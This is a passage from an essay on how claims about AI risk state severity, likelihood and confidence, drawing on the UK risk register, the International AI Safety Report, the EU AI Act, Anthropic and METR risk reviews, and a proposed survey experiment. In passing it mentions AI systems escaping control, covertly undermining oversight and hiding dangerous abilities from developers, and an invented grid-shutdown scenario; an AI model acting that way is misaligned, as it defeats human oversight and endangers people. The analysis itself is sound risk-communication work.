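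The register itself is a useful test of whether claims about transformative AI would fit on a grid at all. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and contains 95 risks and scenarios. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the UK Government, officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. This fixes the size of the event before anyone estimates its chance, as in a forecasting tournament. They score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and the likelihood on this scale:

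| Likelihood score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Under 0.2% | 0.2–1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | Over 25% |

The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition also describes a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the scores. In the summary of each risk, lines extending from its dot on the grid show how uncertain the scores are. The grid therefore shows severity, likelihood and some indication of confidence together, which neither a Met Office colour nor a Torino score does. The 2023 edition also had cells that grew towards the worst corner. However, it kept the scores from 1 to 5, and the labels made much more difference than the cells in Sutherland and colleagues' experiments.

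AI doesn't have its own dot on the risk matrix. The UK Government treats it, like climate change, as a "chronic" risk, one that does its damage gradually over many years and needs a separate kind of assessment. Officials do have to consider how AI affects the risks on the matrix. For example, it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

Someone could still try to plot Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. The register covers five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for attacks and other malicious acts. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance in ten years would be just over 5% in five years, which scores 4, and about 2% in two years, which scores 3. An AI system turning on people wouldn't clearly be either an accident or an attack, so the same estimate could fit in either of two cells.

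If officials treated extinction as an accident, it would be in the same cell as a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which the guide also rates as catastrophic with a 5–25% chance. The top impact category has no upper limit. If a disaster that kills 100,000 people in Britain scored 5, and each additional point meant a disaster five times as bad, the death of everyone in the country would score about 9.

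The likelihood scale also groups very different probabilities together at both ends. A one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1, while a 30% chance of extinction and Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% both score 5. The government set the highest threshold at 25% because it considers everything on the register fairly unlikely. That makes sense for floods and power cuts, but it hides one of the biggest disagreements about AI.

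Economic transformation would be even harder to plot. It would probably happen over years, so officials would class it as chronic, and the impact scale measures only harm. An economist who expects AI to double incomes and put a third of workers out of work could enter the lost jobs but not the higher incomes.

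## How can a claim about AI state its size, chance and basis?

Governments and AI companies mostly describe the dangers of AI in sentences rather than on grids. A sentence can include severity, likelihood and confidence, but some of the most prominent recent documents omit one of these or merge it with another.

### What officials and companies write now

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Over 100 experts wrote it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues want institutions to be able to act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk, but their executive summary gives much more help with severity. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control", and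 state that current systems can't yet cause this. The summary gives no probability that later systems will. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, they also warn that experts' views on this likelihood vary widely. A policymaker would want to know whether that means a spread from 0.1% to 1% or one from 1% to 90%.

The summary's outlook for 2030 has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but they don't indicate which is most likely. The full report also includes forecasts of AI's capabilities. They are more informative about evidence, explaining in the introduction that there is now robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the case for dangers from future AI relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. That amounts to a statement of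 confidence, though it covers whole groups of risks at once.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition doesn't include confidence, and "combination" leaves open whether to multiply the two. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the definition seems to call for numbers, but the Act also protects fundamental rights, and there is no obvious unit for the severity of a lost right.

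In practice the Act sorts AI systems into levels. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the rules for a system depend on its level, with few or none for spam filters and computer games. Readers can't work out the probability and severity of harm from the level, just as they can't from an amber weather warning. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to estimate both, in either words or numbers.

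Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is far more detailed. It divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, into separate claims. The report calls it "unlikely" that models have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight unnoticed. It calls severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and some kinds of catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated". Critics can therefore identify the step they dispute, as they can with Joe Carlsmith's chain of probabilities. But if one reader takes "somewhat unlikely" to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 40%, they will get different results when they combine the steps.

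Several of the claims are about "expected harm", which combines likelihood and severity, so "expected harm is low" could be true of a frequent nuisance or a very unlikely catastrophe.

The overall rating has the same problem. Anthropic (2025) called the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would contribute to a later catastrophe very low but not completely negligible. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, it chose "Very low but not negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can't tell from these words how much the risk rose. They would fit a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

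The severity can also get lost when others repeat the rating. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) correctly reported the change from "very low" to "low", but described the danger as "smaller hazards". Anthropic repeatedly mentions catastrophic harm in its claims about the danger.

Anthropic handled confidence better, because it let readers see that its grounds had weakened and why. Axios quotes the company as saying of Model 2, an unreleased system, that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

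Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also show that an assessor can judge a rating separately from its basis. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR could have made that criticism even if it thought the rating was correct. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw extensive non-public data for this review, and Anthropic had the right to redact such information, so outsiders have to take some of the evidence on trust.

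According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" describes what the model might be able to do, not how much damage anyone would do with it. "Couldn't rule out" means that the available evidence didn't settle the question, and someone could write it whether they put the chance at 2% or 60%.

A company's wording also depends on its audience. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it was possible that its models would develop too quickly for adequate safety measures to be put in place. Companies selling shares list what could go wrong partly to protect against lawsuits, so "possible" here isn't an estimate of likelihood. It doesn't contradict the "low" in the risk report, though an investor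 who read both might think it did.

| Source of the claim | Severity | Likelihood | Confidence or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, summary and introduction | "Severe" if the risks materialise | No probability for loss of control | Robust for some risks, mostly models and theory for future ones |
| EU AI Act, definition of risk | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, August risk report | "Catastrophic" | "Unlikely", "very unlikely", or merged with severity in "low" | Lower than before for Model 2, with a reason |
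| OpenAI on Astra, as reported | "Critical" capabilities, no amount of damage | Can't rule it out | Not enough to settle the question |
| Anthropic to investors, as reported | Inadequate safety measures, no amount of damage | Possible | None given |

### What a fuller claim needs

"Catastrophe" is too loose to describe the outcome. For Grey and Segerie, a catastrophe only has to *affect* a tenth of humanity, for instance through mass unemployment that destabilises economies, while the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to predict the *deaths* of that many people. A speaker should therefore give both the number of people and what happens to them. Grey and Segerie reproduce a scheme by Nick Bostrom that similarly uses one scale for how many people and generations a danger reaches and another for how badly it affects each person. Claims about benefits need both parts too, since a drug that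 adds a week to a billion lives is very different from one that adds ten years.

A claim should state its probability, time period and conditions in the same sentence. Evan Hubinger gave the 10% figure and Jacob Coxon gave the 2030 date in separate posts, but headline writers combined them. Journalists often quote a single sentence, so readers may never see a condition stated in the next one.

The speaker should give their best estimate as both a percentage and odds, such as "4% (1 in 25)". The public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell enormously when researchers added examples and asked for odds, so a speaker who writes down both forms may notice that they believe only one of them. Odds also help readers with very small numbers, because it is easy to miss a zero in 0.001%. A range is clearer in percentages alone, because in "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 8" the larger number stands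 for the smaller chance.

A range also needs a defined meaning, and the most useful one is probably how far the speaker thinks new evidence could move the estimate by a given date. That shows whether their 4% is more like the chance of a die roll or the chance that the engineer's new machine fails.

The basis can be stated in a few words, such as "my own judgement" or "a model fitted to past accidents". If the evidence is secret, the speaker should say who else has seen it. The speaker should also name a finding that would change the estimate and give the new number. Critics would then know what to look for, and the speaker couldn't easily pretend afterwards that the finding didn't matter.

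Any recommendation should have its own sentence, because it depends on costs and values as well as on the estimate.

### A disaster and a cure

The speakers, predictions and numbers in these examples are invented for illustration. The first is about a catastrophe:

> If companies keep building more capable AI and governments add no major new rules, I think there is about a 4% chance (1 in 25) that an AI system its developers can't control kills at least 800 million people by the end of 2040. This is my own judgement, not a calculation, and new evidence by 2030 could move it to between 1% and 12%. I will raise it to about 12% if evaluators find by then that a widely used model has been hiding dangerous abilities from its developers, and lower it to about 2% if they don't. I think governments should require outside testing before companies train more powerful models.

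A headline could read, "Researcher's guess: without new rules, 4% chance AI kills 800 million by 2040." This keeps the outcome, date, main condition, probability and a hint of the basis, but drops the range, the words "at least" and the evidence that would change the estimate.

Readers can use the full version to check whether the speaker is consistent. The two future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out at today's 4%:

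20% × 12% + 80% × 2% = 4%.

The speaker must therefore think evaluators have about a 20% chance of finding such a model. If they tell an interviewer that this chance is 50%, their estimate should already be 7%.

The second example is about a benefit:

> If regulators keep today's standards for drug trials and funding for cancer research doesn't fall, I think there is about a 30% chance that drugs designed with AI halve the cancer death rate in rich countries between 2025 and the end of 2040. I based this on how long past drugs took to reach patients, plus a guess about how many AI designs will work. New evidence by 2032 could move my estimate to anywhere between 10% and 65%. If at least five such drugs pass final-stage trials by then, I will raise it to about 60%. If not, I will lower it to about 20%. I think health ministries should pay for more trial sites now.

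The headline version is "Researcher's estimate: 30% chance AI drugs halve rich countries' cancer deaths by 2040". By the same arithmetic, the speaker puts the chance of the five successful drugs at 25%.

This outcome is harder to define than the disaster. Cancer deaths might also fall because fewer people smoke or because doctors find tumours earlier, so the speaker would need a rule for deciding how much of the fall was due to AI.

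If the estimated chance that AI will halve cancer deaths by 2040 is 30%, then "AI could halve cancer deaths by 2040" and "AI probably won't halve cancer deaths by 2040" are equally faithful to the estimate. A newspaper would probably prefer the first, but the second would leave readers with a very different impression. Including the 30% lets readers see that both are true.

### How the format could fail

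The estimate in the first example takes about 100 words, even without the recommendation, while the Center for AI Safety's statement has 22. Few people will read the longer version on a phone, and hundreds of signatories would not agree on its numbers. A joint statement could instead define one outcome, period and set of conditions, then print each signatory's probability beside their name.

Headline writers could often include more information without using more words. The CBS News headline about Hubinger, "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"", is twelve words long. So is "Anthropic researcher's estimate: over 10% chance AI kills all humans by 2036", which adds the time period and drops the misleading "could".

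No format can stop people from quoting selectively. The most quotable number in the first example is the 12%, and a headline such as "AI death risk could hit 12%, researcher warns" would triple the speaker's estimate using their own figures. A speaker who expects hostile or careless coverage could publish only the first sentence and the basis, and link to the rest. Readers would then have to follow the link to learn how firm the estimate is.

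False precision is a more serious problem. Nobody can tell a 4% chance of an AI disaster from a 5% chance, and the word "about" is easy to overlook. The range may not help much, since people in earlier experiments judged figures about equally uncertain whether their ranges were narrow or wide. The format could even make things worse, because someone who knows nothing about AI can fill in every part and appear to have studied the question. The sentences about future evidence give some protection, because a person who has made up a number will struggle to name a finding that would change it, and others can check whether the named finding is relevant to the danger.

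A severe outcome may also lead readers to overlook the information given with it, since those who neglect probability may react to a 4% chance much as they would to a 40% chance. Campaigners have a reason to encourage this. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". They also acknowledge that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Such stories might win support for a good law but leave people with a poor idea of the danger.

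Adding "and a 96% chance that this doesn't happen" might make the claim more balanced, and the IPCC suggests in its guidance giving both sides of a probability. But the addition might also reassure people too much, because a 4% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is terrible.

### An experiment to settle it

To test whether the format works, researchers would need to vary severity, likelihood, basis and format independently. They would also need to keep the event the same, because readers may find a small disaster more believable than a huge one.

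Participants could each read one claim by a fictional researcher about an AI system shutting down a country's power grid for a month. In half the versions, hospitals and waterworks have backup power and 1,000 people die. In the other half, they have none and 10 million die. The researcher gives the shutdown a 1%, 10% or 50% chance, based either on a guess or on years of tests. Some participants read this in the full format and others in a headline-length version. A third group reads only that AI "could" shut down the grid and how many people would die. That makes 24 versions that state a chance and its basis, and two that state neither.

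The researchers would then ask participants what the speaker had claimed about the number of deaths, the probability of the shutdown and the strength of the evidence. They would ask separately what participants themselves believed and what they wanted the government to do, because a participant who distrusts the speaker could correctly report a claim of 10% but believe 1%.

If the format works, participants' answers about likelihood will follow the stated probability and stay the same when the death toll changes, so those who read about 10 million deaths won't report a higher probability. Their answers about evidence will depend only on whether the speaker guessed or ran tests, not on whether the stated chance is 1% or 50%. Separately, if support for action is the same at 1% as at 50%, participants are probably neglecting probability, even if they can repeat it accurately.

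The study would have to be large. Suppose severity shifts readers' estimates when the claim is vague by as much as it did in the French experiment on insomnia and deafness (d = 0.23), but has no effect in the full format. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 800 people for each combination of severity and format, or 4,800 in total. If the full format only halved the shift, the study would need about 19,000.

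A cheaper second stage could test what happens when people pass the claim on. Each participant would write a headline for what they had read, and new participants would answer the same questions from those headlines alone. The researchers could also question the original participants again a week later to see whether they remembered the probability or only the deaths. Another version could replace the deaths with lives saved by a new drug.

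Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this on claims about AI. The Harvard survey measured the audience's own views, and Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would mobilise people, not what people thought the messages claimed. A message could do well in their test because readers had misunderstood it.
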